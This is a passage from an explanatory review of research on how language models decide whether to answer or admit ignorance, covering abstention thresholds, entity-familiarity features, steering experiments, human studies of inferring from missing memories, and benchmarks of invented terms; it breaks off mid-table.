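The fine-tuning recipes also set a threshold, which their designers chose through the labels. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat to decline a question unless it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. The model has an even chance of doing that when it gets a question right 93% of the time, so the threshold is roughly 93%. By the formula, that threshold suits a penalty of about 14 points for a wrong answer. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning adds the marker only after five misses out of five, which has an even chance of happening when the model gets a question right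 13% of the time. That threshold suits a penalty of about 0.15 points. A model with the same knowledge and the same internal signal could therefore admit ignorance at very different rates under the two recipes.

### Changing the threshold with a prompt

Prompting alone can also change how often a model declines to answer. When Cheng and colleagues told the original Llama-2-7b-chat to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it went from almost never declining to declining 54% of the quiz questions it didn't know. So the model already had some ability to recognize gaps in its knowledge, and the extra training made it use that ability more.

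Another experiment trained the model on several sets of labels together, each made with a different cut-off. Each training question included a confidence level indicating how cautious the model should be. A user could then make the trained model more or less cautious by changing that number in the prompt.

Kalai and colleagues tried something similar with four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added the scoring rule to each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions, stating how much credit the model would get for declining. All four models declined more often when declining earned more credit. At the equivalent of a one-point penalty, including the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

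However, the models did not become cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Under the three-point penalty, a model that gets a share *p* of its answers right averages *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, points per answer, which is negative when *p* is below 75%. So more than a quarter of the answers each model gave under that penalty were wrong, although answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The models may have overestimated their chances or used too low a threshold.

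Differences in prompts also make studies harder to compare. A model that almost never says it does not know under a plain prompt may say so often when the researchers invite it to, even though its knowledge is the same in both cases.

### When the words follow another cue

Training teaches a model to say "I don't know" in response to whatever distinguishes the examples labelled that way, which may not be missing knowledge. For example, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports that after knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, a model used its "I don't know" marker on 42% of the answerable questions in SelfAware, a question set from Yin and colleagues, but on only 16% of the unanswerable ones.

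A small model's use of the marker on answerable questions may be partly reasonable, because it can't answer many of them correctly and the marker is often accurate. But it should also use the marker on questions nobody can answer, and it usually didn't. It had been trained on questions with known answers, and had learned to add the marker when it was likely to get one wrong. An open question about life elsewhere in the universe may not look like a hard quiz question, so the model can write a fluent opinion without the marker.

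The model did better on two other sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. It used the marker on 67% of the unanswerable questions in both sets, compared with 50% and 47% of the answerable ones. Whether a model appears to have learned to admit ignorance can therefore depend on which kind of unanswerable question is used to test it.

Cheng and colleagues got a much higher refusal rate with a third kind of question, about artificial entities. They made these by altering the attributes of existing entities, so no model could have learned the answers. With only a prompt asking it to admit ignorance, Llama-2-7b-chat declined 92% of these questions, compared with 54% of the real quiz questions it didn't know. After fine-tuning, it declined 98% of the artificial ones. The model may have been responding to the oddness of the entities, which would not help it notice that it lacks a particular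 fact about a famous person.

The topic of a question is another possible cue. Before the knowledge-weighted training, Llama 3.2-3B scored zero on 67% of the medical questions and 14% of the science questions. A model trained on labels like these could partly reproduce them by marking medical answers often and science answers rarely, without checking whether it knew any particular fact.

The trained model does more than that, because within each subject it marked wrong answers more often than right ones. When the researchers added a paragraph of relevant knowledge to the prompt, the share of correct general answers it marked fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. The questions were worded the same way, so the model was responding to more than their style. It may still use topic, which would help explain why it marked so few of its wrong science answers.

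### How much a trained threshold explains

Models can differ greatly in how often they admit ignorance because their thresholds for doing so differ. Developers can raise or lower the threshold through the labels, the weights or the scoring rule, and users can shift it with a prompt. Developers could also set a different threshold for each subject, for instance by rewarding caution more in medicine than in history. A model might then admit ignorance more often in a familiar field just because developers trained it to be careful there.

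A confidence threshold can separate known from unknown questions only if the model's confidence differs between them. Suppose a model's confidence about Roman history is about 90% when it knows the answer and 40% when it doesn't. If it declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 75%, it will decline nearly all the questions it can't answer and few that it can. Suppose that for Byzantine history its confidence averages 80% in both cases, with the same spread. A higher threshold will make it decline more questions, but at the same rate whether or not it knows the answer. Training could improve this only by changing the model's confidence or by teaching it to use some other signal.

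A single threshold can also miss more of a model's wrong answers in a field it knows well, if familiarity with the field raises the model's confidence even when it is wrong. This could explain why, in the knowledge-weighted results, the model marked 22% of its wrong answers in science, its best subject, and 51% in medicine, its worst. The smaller number of markers in its science training could explain the difference equally well.

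Neither explanation accounts for the differences in sensitivity (*d′*). The same method separated right from wrong answers best on the general questions, less well on science and worst on medicine, so sensitivity did not simply rise with knowledge. The three question sets differ in style and difficulty as well as subject, and any of these differences could affect how clearly the model's internal signal distinguishes answers it knows from those it doesn't.

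## How recognising a name affects whether a model answers or declines

The name in a question is often a good clue to whether a model has the answer. A model that has read thousands of pages about LeBron James has probably stored his date of birth, but it has stored nothing about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. Several research groups have found signals inside models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In some models these signals affect whether the model answers or declines, and they may help explain why models invent facts about people they know little about.

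### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few patterns, called features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. A feature is often active on one recognizable kind of text.

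In symbols, the autoencoder approximates the activity *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *aⱼ dⱼ*,

where *dⱼ* is the pattern for feature *j*, *aⱼ* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Nearly all the *aⱼ* are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers can test what a feature does by adding a multiple of *dⱼ* to *x* while the model runs, which is called steering.

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they looked for features that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse, in all four categories.

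The best features were in the models' middle layers. In the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and another responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the altered title "20 Angry Men". The features don't depend only on odd spellings. When the researchers tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, features for unknown names were more active and features for known names were less active.

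### From recognition to declining

The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by asking the assistant version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some of them at first, and almost all of them when the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of it could produce that feature, refusals fell sharply.

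Steering could also make the model respond wrongly to particular names. The model declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player when the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature. It normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when they turned up the known-name feature. On average, though, turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The steering was strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. Its effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

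The researchers found the features in the base model, and the same features affected how often the assistant declined to answer. Post-training therefore probably linked declining to a signal the base model already had.

The features also affect whether the model retrieves a fact. To answer a question about a person, a model has to carry information from the name to the end of the prompt, where it chooses the next word. Components called attention heads do this, and they draw more on known names than on unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature made them draw less on a known name too. If a model steered this way declines to answer a question about a famous player, it may have partly lost access to the answer.

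A model might decline to answer by default, with recognition of a name suppressing that tendency, or it might answer by default and decline only when something marks the name as unknown.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). According to Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, they found that this model declines to answer by default, unless a name activates features for known entities, which suppress the tendency to decline. The model hallucinates when these features suppress the refusal even though it lacks the answer.

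Kazei also describes Gemma 2 as declining by default, but the steering results fit answering by default at least as well. If Gemma 2 declined by default, removing the unknown-name feature should have left most refusals in place, and turning up the known-name feature should have prevented many of them, but roughly the opposite happened.

### A model that answers by default

Kazei found a clear case of answering by default in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. He asked it 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about well-known facts and others about obscure ones, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The rest were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends.

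| Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-known, before the cutoff** | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| **Obscure, before the cutoff** | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| **After the cutoff** | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model got 156 of the earlier questions wrong and did not decline any. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events, and they nearly always began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei concludes that the cutoff triggers refusals, not the model's uncertainty. He wrote many of the later questions to elicit refusals, which inflates the number of refusals but can't explain why there were none on the earlier questions.

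But the date can't be the whole explanation. Nearly every later question names a year, yet the model declined only 37% of the later questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to predict which of these questions the model would decline. The probe was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only information about the question. This suggests that something in the model's internal activity also helps determine whether it declines, although the probe may mostly detect that the model is about to write "As of".

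The steering results support that reading. When Kazei changed the model's internal activity to push it towards declining on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, nearly all its replies began with the words of a refusal, but only about a third declined and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal activity, had about the same effect.

Pushing in the opposite direction makes Qwen3-1.7B answer questions it would otherwise decline, which helps test whether its refusals are accurate. On 30 such questions, the strongest push produced 23 wrong answers and at most two right ones. The same push left 93% of the model's correct answers intact, so it probably didn't destroy knowledge the model had. The model's refusals therefore seem accurate, but it declines only one kind of question.

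Other small models behaved very differently on the same questions. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the later questions that it did not answer correctly, and Gemma 2 2B fell between Llama and Qwen. Llama also declined 62.9% of a sample from PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular entities, while Qwen declined 1.7%. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, since Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly. This is plausible, but the models also differ in pretraining, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by varying only the post-training.

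### Degrees of familiarity

A model can be more or less familiar with a name. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment could not show this because they discarded entities in the middle of the range. In 2024, Gottesman and Geva had already used probes to estimate how much a model knows about an entity before the model writes anything. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports that these probes predicted how accurately the model would answer questions about that entity.

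Brzezinka built a similar probe for Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. He sorted 1,200 real people and cities into ten bands by how often their Wikipedia pages were viewed, and added 240 invented names. He tested twelve models from four families: Bielik and PLLuM, which were trained extensively on Polish text, and Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which are general multilingual models.

In the largest model of each family, the probe rated a real name above an invented one 86–93% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from the names' spelling, because a classifier given only their letters did so 79% of the time.

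Among real names, the probe's score rose with popularity mainly in the Polish-trained models. The correlation was 0.57 in the largest Bielik model, against 0.11 in the largest Qwen3 and 0.09 in the largest Gemma-4. Extra training on Polish text seems to be responsible. When PLLuM's developers trained Mistral-NeMo further on Polish to make their 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28. It rose from 0.19 to 0.36 for their 8-billion-parameter model, which is based on Llama 3.1. Learning more about a field can therefore give a model a finer internal measure of how familiar a name is.

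But this finer measure did not lead models to admit ignorance. The largest Bielik and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers and never declined, and the largest Qwen3 model never declined either. Of the four models, only Gemma-4-12B declined, and its familiarity signal was among the least graded.

Brzezinka could raise or lower Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate by changing the activity in one layer. He computed the difference between the model's average activity on well-known athletes and on obscure or invented ones, then added or subtracted that pattern. Shifting the activity for well-known athletes towards that for unfamiliar ones raised refusals from 24% to 100%. The opposite shift lowered refusals for obscure or invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Random patterns of the same size never made it decline and often turned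 its output into nonsense.

Ferrando and colleagues found only a small effect in one direction, so this is stronger evidence that familiarity can control whether a model declines, though it comes from one model and 126 athletes. Brzezinka used the same athletes to build the pattern and to test it. He also applied it throughout the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses familiarity in this way. Some evidence without steering suggests that it does, since the well-known athletes Gemma-4-12B declined to discuss were mostly those with the lowest familiarity signal.

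Whether a model declines also depends on the kind of subject named. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but 3% of the time for real cities. Brzezinka thinks the model is especially cautious about biographies. Its developers may have set different thresholds for different subjects, though the model may also know more about cities, which could explain part of the gap.

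### Why middling familiarity could be the most dangerous

A model that answers whenever it recognizes a name will invent an answer when it recognizes the name but hasn't learned the fact. This should be rare for names it has never seen, because it declines to answer, and for very famous people, because it has usually learned the fact. We would therefore expect it to invent answers most often about people whose names it recognizes but who are not very famous.

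For example, suppose that a model answers if and only if it recognizes the name, and that it has facts only about names it recognizes. Give it 100 questions about each of three groups:

| Names | Recognizes the name | Has the fact | Answers wrongly | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Almost unknown** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| **Moderately familiar** | 70 | 20 | 50 | 63% |
| **Famous** | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100% |

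Wrong answers peak in the middle group, but the hallucination rate keeps rising. If *r* is the share of names the model recognizes and *a* is the share of questions whose answers it has, it answers wrongly on *r* − *a* of all questions. Its hallucination rate is

(*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*),

because this rate counts only the questions it can't answer correctly. A model that always recognizes famous names never declines to answer about them, so it invents an answer every time it lacks a fact. It makes few such errors only because it lacks few facts.

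The peak depends on the model declining when a name is unfamiliar. A model that always answers is wrong on a fraction 1 − *a* of all questions, and this fraction is highest for the names it knows least about.

### Whether invention peaks in the middle

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested part of this prediction alongside their main benchmark. They asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The real artworks were by little-known artists in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Models gave false answers more often about the real items and declined more often about the invented ones.

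This fits the rising half of the prediction. The comparison should if anything have produced more false answers about invented items, because any specific answer about an invented painting is false, while a model can be right about a real one. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training text, which makes a model more likely to guess, while invented items leave none. But the invented titles may also have sounded odd, which could have led models to decline. The comparison included no famous artworks or papers, so it can't show whether false answers become rarer again for the most famous items.

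Brzezinka's results for athletes go the other way. Gemma-4-12B declined 81% of questions about obscure real athletes but only 64% of those about invented ones. With 42 athletes in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09). In his larger set of names, the model declined more often for invented names (62%) than for real ones (44%), but some of those real names are famous. These results leave it unclear whether Gemma-4-12B handles invented names better than obscure real ones.

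*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) covers a wider range of familiarity. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, giving a short description of each and telling the models to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognize it. An entity's NameRank score is the share of models that state a specific, correct fact that the description doesn't give away. Winners of the Nobel, Turing and Fields prizes scored above 0.95, working researchers averaged 0.40, and gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12. Li and Shi write that a leading model asked about one of these medallists will usually reply "unknown".

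That suggests many models do decline when they fail to recognize a real person, at least when the prompt invites it. But the score doesn't show whether refusals rise steadily as recognition falls, because a refusal and an invented biography both count as zero. Li and Shi note that some models never refuse and confidently fabricate instead, so for those models a low score means more invented biographies.

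Models that always answer behave as the formula predicts. Bielik-11B never declined, and its share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular band to 68% in the most popular, so its false answers were most common for the most obscure names. Its developers could make false answers much rarer by training it to decline on unfamiliar names, but it would still answer wrongly about many names of middling popularity.

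The prediction of a peak therefore applies only to some models, and even for those the evidence is weak. A better test would measure both refusals and wrong answers in the same model, for names ranging from invented to famous. It would also need to include questions about different facts, because a model may have learned a great deal about a person but not their birthday.

### False answers that draw on real knowledge

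If a model answers because it recognises a name, its internal states may be much the same for wrong answers as for correct ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by grouping false answers by how much they depended on the name. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong link between him and the city. When it says that an unfamiliar person was born in Portland, it may just be picking a plausible city.

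To measure this, the researchers had two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 factual sentences. They blocked the flow of information from the name and recorded how much each prediction changed. If a false answer changed more than correct answers did on average, they called it associated, meaning it drew on something the model had learned about the subject. They called the other false answers unassociated.

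Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors, which drew on real knowledge of the subject, and 7,381 unassociated errors. For the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Llama therefore made fewer errors about the most popular subjects, but 29% of those errors were associated, compared with about 1% for the least popular.

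The researchers then tested five signals that might separate false answers from correct ones. The table gives the results for Llama as the probability that a signal ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random correct one, where 50% is chance:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal activity at the name** | 65% | 91% |
| **Attention to the name** | 58% | 92% |
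| **Internal activity at the end of the prompt** | 69% | 93% |
| **Probability of the answer** | 49% | 86% |
| **Popularity of the subject** | 48% | 87% |

The first signal is based on Gottesman and Geva's probe. It works well when the model has little relevant knowledge, but much less well when the model uses real knowledge to produce a false answer (an associated error). The probability of the answer, a common measure of confidence, is useless for associated errors.

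Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and much less whether its answer is true. Their way of sorting errors somewhat exaggerates this contrast, because every associated error depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. A signal that measured only this dependence would therefore have trouble distinguishing associated errors from correct answers. The 69% for activity at the end of the prompt also shows some information about correctness remains.

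The distinction still matters when training a model to decline. After the researchers trained Llama to decline on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors, compared with 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to catch associated errors. Training directly on those errors raised refusals on them only to 33%.

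### Whether recognition is self-knowledge

Recognizing a name gives a model some self-knowledge, because it can usually answer more questions about entities whose names it recognizes. Ferrando and colleagues caution that recognizing an entity need not imply other forms of self-knowledge.

These models process text from left to right, so their activity at one word can't depend on the words after it. If one prompt begins "Barack Obama studied in" and another begins "Barack Obama was born in", the activity at "Obama" is identical in both. A feature that responds at the name therefore can't show that the model has one fact and lacks the other. The model needs a later signal for that, formed after it has processed the words that specify which fact is needed.

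Such signals seem to exist but are weaker. In the assistant version of Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active just before the answer, that separated wrong answers from right ones 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed. Kazei's probe also predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer correctly. Even with refusals left out, it beat the best classifier based on the question by about 21 percentage points on PopQA and 18 on TriviaQA. It did much worse on Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei did not separate errors that drew on real knowledge from other errors, so the probe may have mostly detected the others, which are easier to detect.

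Models also describe their own recognition poorly. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various entities, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognized better. Each model's rankings correlated with how widely other models knew the names (about 0.6), but among names the model demonstrably knew, they were unrelated to its own record. Restricting the comparison to those names could lower the correlation, but the result would look the same if models mostly repeat how famous someone is. The models did almost always choose a name they knew over an invented one.

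Tests of self-knowledge can therefore give very different results depending on how their questions vary. A model can get a high *d′* just by recognizing names if half the questions are about famous people and half are about invented ones. But when all the questions are about one famous person, recognizing the name doesn't help, and the model has to detect which facts about that person it lacks.

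## Whether knowing more about a topic helps a model notice what is missing

If a language model's knowledge works like a person's, a model that knows a topic well should be better at noticing that it lacks a fact, or that a question is about something that doesn't exist. Someone who has read five biographies of Napoleon and doesn't remember a trip to Brazil can be fairly sure he never went there. Someone who knows only Napoleon's name doesn't remember one either, but can conclude almost nothing from that.

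### What a failure to remember can tell you

In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) describe asking a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was certain he hadn't, because he had no memory of it. He was assuming that meeting a president is memorable, and that he knew his own life well enough to have kept the memory.

A formula shows how much this depends on expertise. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before someone searches their memory, and *r* the probability that they would remember it if it were true. If they never remember anything false, then after they search and find nothing, the probability that the claim is true is

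*p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *pr*).

If a claim has an even chance of being true, an expert who would remember 90% of such facts can lower that probability to 9% after failing to recall it, while a novice who would remember 10% of them can lower it only to 47%.

The formula fails for anyone who remembers things that aren't true, and language models often produce an answer whether or not they have stored one. Suppose the expert would also "remember" 90% of false claims. The expert would then be just as likely to find nothing in memory for a true claim as for a false one, so the probability that the claim is true would stay at 50% despite the expert's knowledge. Knowledge can therefore help a model in this way only if the model also has a usable internal signal of whether it has stored an answer.

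Someone who makes this inference also concludes that a claim is false, which isn't the same as admitting ignorance. A person who knows Adam Kalai's career in detail but can't recall his birthday shouldn't conclude that he doesn't have one. Expertise should therefore help more with made-up terms and events than with facts that must exist. Even with a made-up term, a novice who says "I don't know that word" avoids a false answer just as well as an expert who says there is no such word.

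### What experiments on people found

Gentner and Collins tested whether people accept this reasoning by giving 14 undergraduates a series of short stories. In one version of a story, a niece who knows a lot about birds remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin. In another version, the niece is five years old and knows very little about birds. The students rated how likely it was that the niece had seen a robin and forgotten it, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly).

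Across ten such scenarios, the average rating was −1.46 when an expert couldn't remember, −0.10 when a novice couldn't remember, and +1.26 when the story didn't mention any failure to remember. A failure to remember also lowered the rating more for memorable things like a robin (3.4 points) than for less memorable things like a wren (0.7 points).

The students judged fictional characters rather than searching their own memories. The experiment is good evidence that people find the inference sensible, but it doesn't show that experts draw it accurately.

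To use the inference on yourself, you also have to know how much of an expert you are. Gentner and Collins suspected that people judge this by how many similar things they can recall. In a separate experiment, they described characters who remembered either two items or five, and expected a failure to remember one more to count for more with five. Instead, it lowered the average rating by 0.6 points with five items and by 1.3 points with two. One explanation they offer is that these stories never said how much the character knew, so the students may not have thought about it. A model would have the same difficulty, because it can't learn from a question about birds how much it knows about birds.

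Knowledge can also help people notice that they have failed to understand something. *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (Miyake and Norman, 1978) studied 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers. Half first spent 25 to 50 minutes practising three commands in a text editor. All 60 then read either an easy or a hard manual for a different editor and said their questions aloud as they read.

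With the easy manual, novices asked about 15.1 concepts on average, and trained students asked about 5.9. With the hard manual, trained students asked about 15.3 concepts, and novices asked about 12.5. Miyake and Norman conclude that people ask the most questions when the material is slightly beyond what they know, and that knowing too little limits their questions as much as knowing too much.

Their evidence that novices miss gaps in hard material is weaker than their title suggests. Each group had only 15 students, and the number of questions varied widely from student to student, with a standard deviation of 7.6, so a difference of 2.8 could easily arise by chance. The difference becomes statistically significant only after the researchers adjust for how talkative each student was, which they measured using the rules of an African board game. The novices still asked about a dozen concepts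 in the hard manual, so they had noticed plenty that they didn't understand.

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, logic and grammar and asked them to guess how well they had done. In some of the tests, students in the bottom quarter put themselves at around the 60th percentile when they were at around the 10th. Kruger and Dunning argue that judging an answer takes much the same skill as producing it, though critics attribute part of the pattern to a statistical artefact. Their explanation is more plausible for logic, which you may need to understand to see that a proof is wrong, than for isolated facts, since you can notice that you don't know someone's birthday without knowing the date.

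Feeling knowledgeable can also make gaps in knowledge harder to notice. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people who rated themselves as experts in a subject claimed to know terms the researchers had invented. They may have taken their familiarity with the subject as a sign that they knew the terms. A model makes a similar mistake when it recognizes a name and then invents a fact about the person.

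### Whether it is easier to know nothing at all

In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues argue instead that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say "I don't know" when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident it is. They offer this as an illustration and don't report a test of it.

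The argument is sound within its limits, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *a* of the questions on a topic but can't tell which ones, and that a needless refusal is as bad as a wrong answer. Its best policy is to answer every question if *a* is above one half and decline every question if *a* is below it. It will then answer wrongly or refuse needlessly on a share of questions equal to the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*, which is 0% if it knows none of the answers, 50% if it knows half, and 10% if it knows 90%.

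A model that knows no Māori can behave perfectly by saying "I don't know" to every question about it, without being able to tell which questions it can answer. Because it needs so little self-knowledge to do this, its perfect behavior isn't evidence that it has much. A model that knew half the answers could have far better self-knowledge and still make more mistakes.

The Māori argument and the argument from expertise could both be right, because the first compares knowing nothing with knowing a little, and the second compares knowing a little with knowing a lot. If both are right, a model would be best at saying accurately what it does not know about a topic when it knows either nothing or a lot about it, and worst when it knows a little.

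Kalai and colleagues add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, and their paper includes an extreme example. Let *X* be all the plausible texts a model could write and *E* the ones that contain errors. The paper measures miscalibration as

*δ* = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|,

where *p̂* is the model's probability, *p* is the probability in the training text, and *A* is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. A model with no knowledge of the language could spread its probability evenly, giving each text 1/|*X*|. Since *X* includes some valid texts as well as all the errors, 1/|*X*| is smaller than 1/|*E*|. No text passes the cut-off, *A* is empty, and *δ* is zero.

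By this measure a model that knows nothing is perfectly calibrated. But it gives the same probability to true and false texts, so its sensitivity is zero. Calibration of this kind is easy to achieve, but it isn't enough for a model to decline the right questions.

The Māori example also holds only if the model recognizes that it doesn't know Māori and has learned to decline in that situation. Chen and colleagues' Classical Chinese model had no knowledge of the internet but still wrote a fluent answer about it.

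### Models that had to know when to stop

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell how much they know about a topic. The researchers generated diaries for thousands of made-up people, with one to eight entries per person, and trained small models on each entry as a separate document. Each entry had a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1" and up to eight short lines such as "Time: Morning". The researchers then asked the models for all of a person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if the model reproduced every entry exactly and stopped after the last one.

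The training text also contained the question and the full answer for 90% of the diarists, which taught the models how to answer. For the diarists in the test, a model had seen only the separate entries, none of which is identified as the last. If Tom wrote five entries, the model's only clue that it should stop after the fifth is that it has never seen a sixth, so stopping there is very close to a lack-of-knowledge inference.

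Some models learned to recall all of a diarist's entries and then stop. After training on 32,000 diarists, the 125-million-parameter version of OPT answered 91.9% of the test questions perfectly, compared with 21.6% for Pythia-70M and 13.1% for Flan-T5 Small. A model that had memorized every entry but chose at random how many to recall, from one to eight, would get 12.5% right, so Flan-T5 Small's low score could come entirely from recalling the wrong number of entries.

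A second version of the experiment supports that reading. When the researchers merged each person's diary entries into a single document, all the Flan-T5 models scored almost perfectly. They could memorize the diaries, but they had trouble working out how many entries there were when the entries were in separate documents. Larger models did better at this in all three families. Prato and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested know how much they know, given sufficient size and training data.

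Models in the experiment also didn't seem to do better on people they knew more about. Accuracy was about the same for people with one diary entry as for people with eight. This is useful evidence because it compares topics within a single model and holds the style of the text fixed. But eight short entries don't give a model much knowledge, and each model had seen everything there was to know about every diarist, so its knowledge of the longer diaries was no more complete than that of the shorter ones.

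More general knowledge didn't consistently help either. OPT did better when it began with its ordinary pretraining than with random weights (91.9% against 82.2%), but Pythia-70M did much worse (21.6% against 45.5%). The 125-million-parameter OPT model kept improving with more diaries, up to 64,000 diarists. However, the larger sets also contained more worked examples of the task, so the improvement may have come from practice rather than knowledge.

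These diaries have no missing entries, so they are of limited use for testing whether a model notices a gap. The researchers could have left Tom's fourth entry out of the training text and checked whether the model invented one. The closest they came was to start a model's answer with the first and third entries, leaving out the second. The models carried on with the fourth. This isn't surprising, because nothing in their training had taught them to point out an omission, but it means that a model can stop in the right place without reacting to a missing entry in the middle.

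All these models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them repeatedly on the diaries until the models had memorized the text. The experiment shows that a model can learn to detect where its knowledge ends when its training includes thousands of examples of doing so. An ordinary assistant's training probably includes far fewer.

### Asking about things that don't exist

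Made-up terms are a good test of the argument from expertise, because an expert should recognize that they aren't real. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. For instance, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and invented an event called "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those that never appear in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens of text.

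They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Another language model judged whether each reply declined to answer. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with human judges at least as well as the human judges agreed with one another. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that didn't decline. A reply that the term isn't real counts as declining, even though it is a correct answer.

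Six popular models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated an average of 16.2% of the time when asked whether something exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The gap was much larger for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a subset of about 1,000 made-up terms, it hallucinated 2.8% of the time when asked if a term exists and 35.0% of the time when asked for its meaning.

A model that rejects a term in one reply and defines it in another seems to have information that it doesn't always use. Asking whether the term exists prompts the model to check, while asking what it means assumes that it exists. The wording probably changes the model's threshold for declining or keeps it from using the information it has.

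A model could get a perfect score on questions about existence by always replying "no", but this can't fully explain the low rates, because most of the models declined far more often on made-up concepts than on common real ones. Models also don't always do better on questions about existence than on other questions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 14.3% of made-up terms when asked if they exist but gave a date for only 0.9% of them, and for made-up names, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally badly on existence and meaning (29.3% and 28.6%).

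A model can correctly decline to answer a question, then draw on loosely related knowledge in the same reply and get it wrong. Jung and Gonen checked 64 refusals by hand and found that 11 made false claims about related things. When they asked Qwen 3 8B about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", it correctly replied that no such event seems to be on record, but then described a 2017 incident that the researchers count as invented.

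Searching its memory for longer before answering might help a model notice what it doesn't know, since failing to remember something is only informative after a proper search. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can set how much it does. At the low setting, it hallucinated on 54.8% of questions about the meaning of made-up terms. At the medium setting, the rate was 41.0%, but this counts only the 80% of answers that the model finished before reaching the length limit. If it had hallucinated in all the unfinished ones, the rate would have been 52.5%, so the benefit may be very small.

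### Whether larger models are harder to fool

Larger models usually know more than smaller ones from the same family, so if knowledge helps, they should fall for fewer made-up terms. The table shows hallucination rates by size, averaged over Jung and Gonen's subsets of terms and names:

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked for its meaning, date or place |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3 1.7B** | 15.2% | 23.5% |
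| **Qwen 3 4B** | 5.8% | 15.7% |
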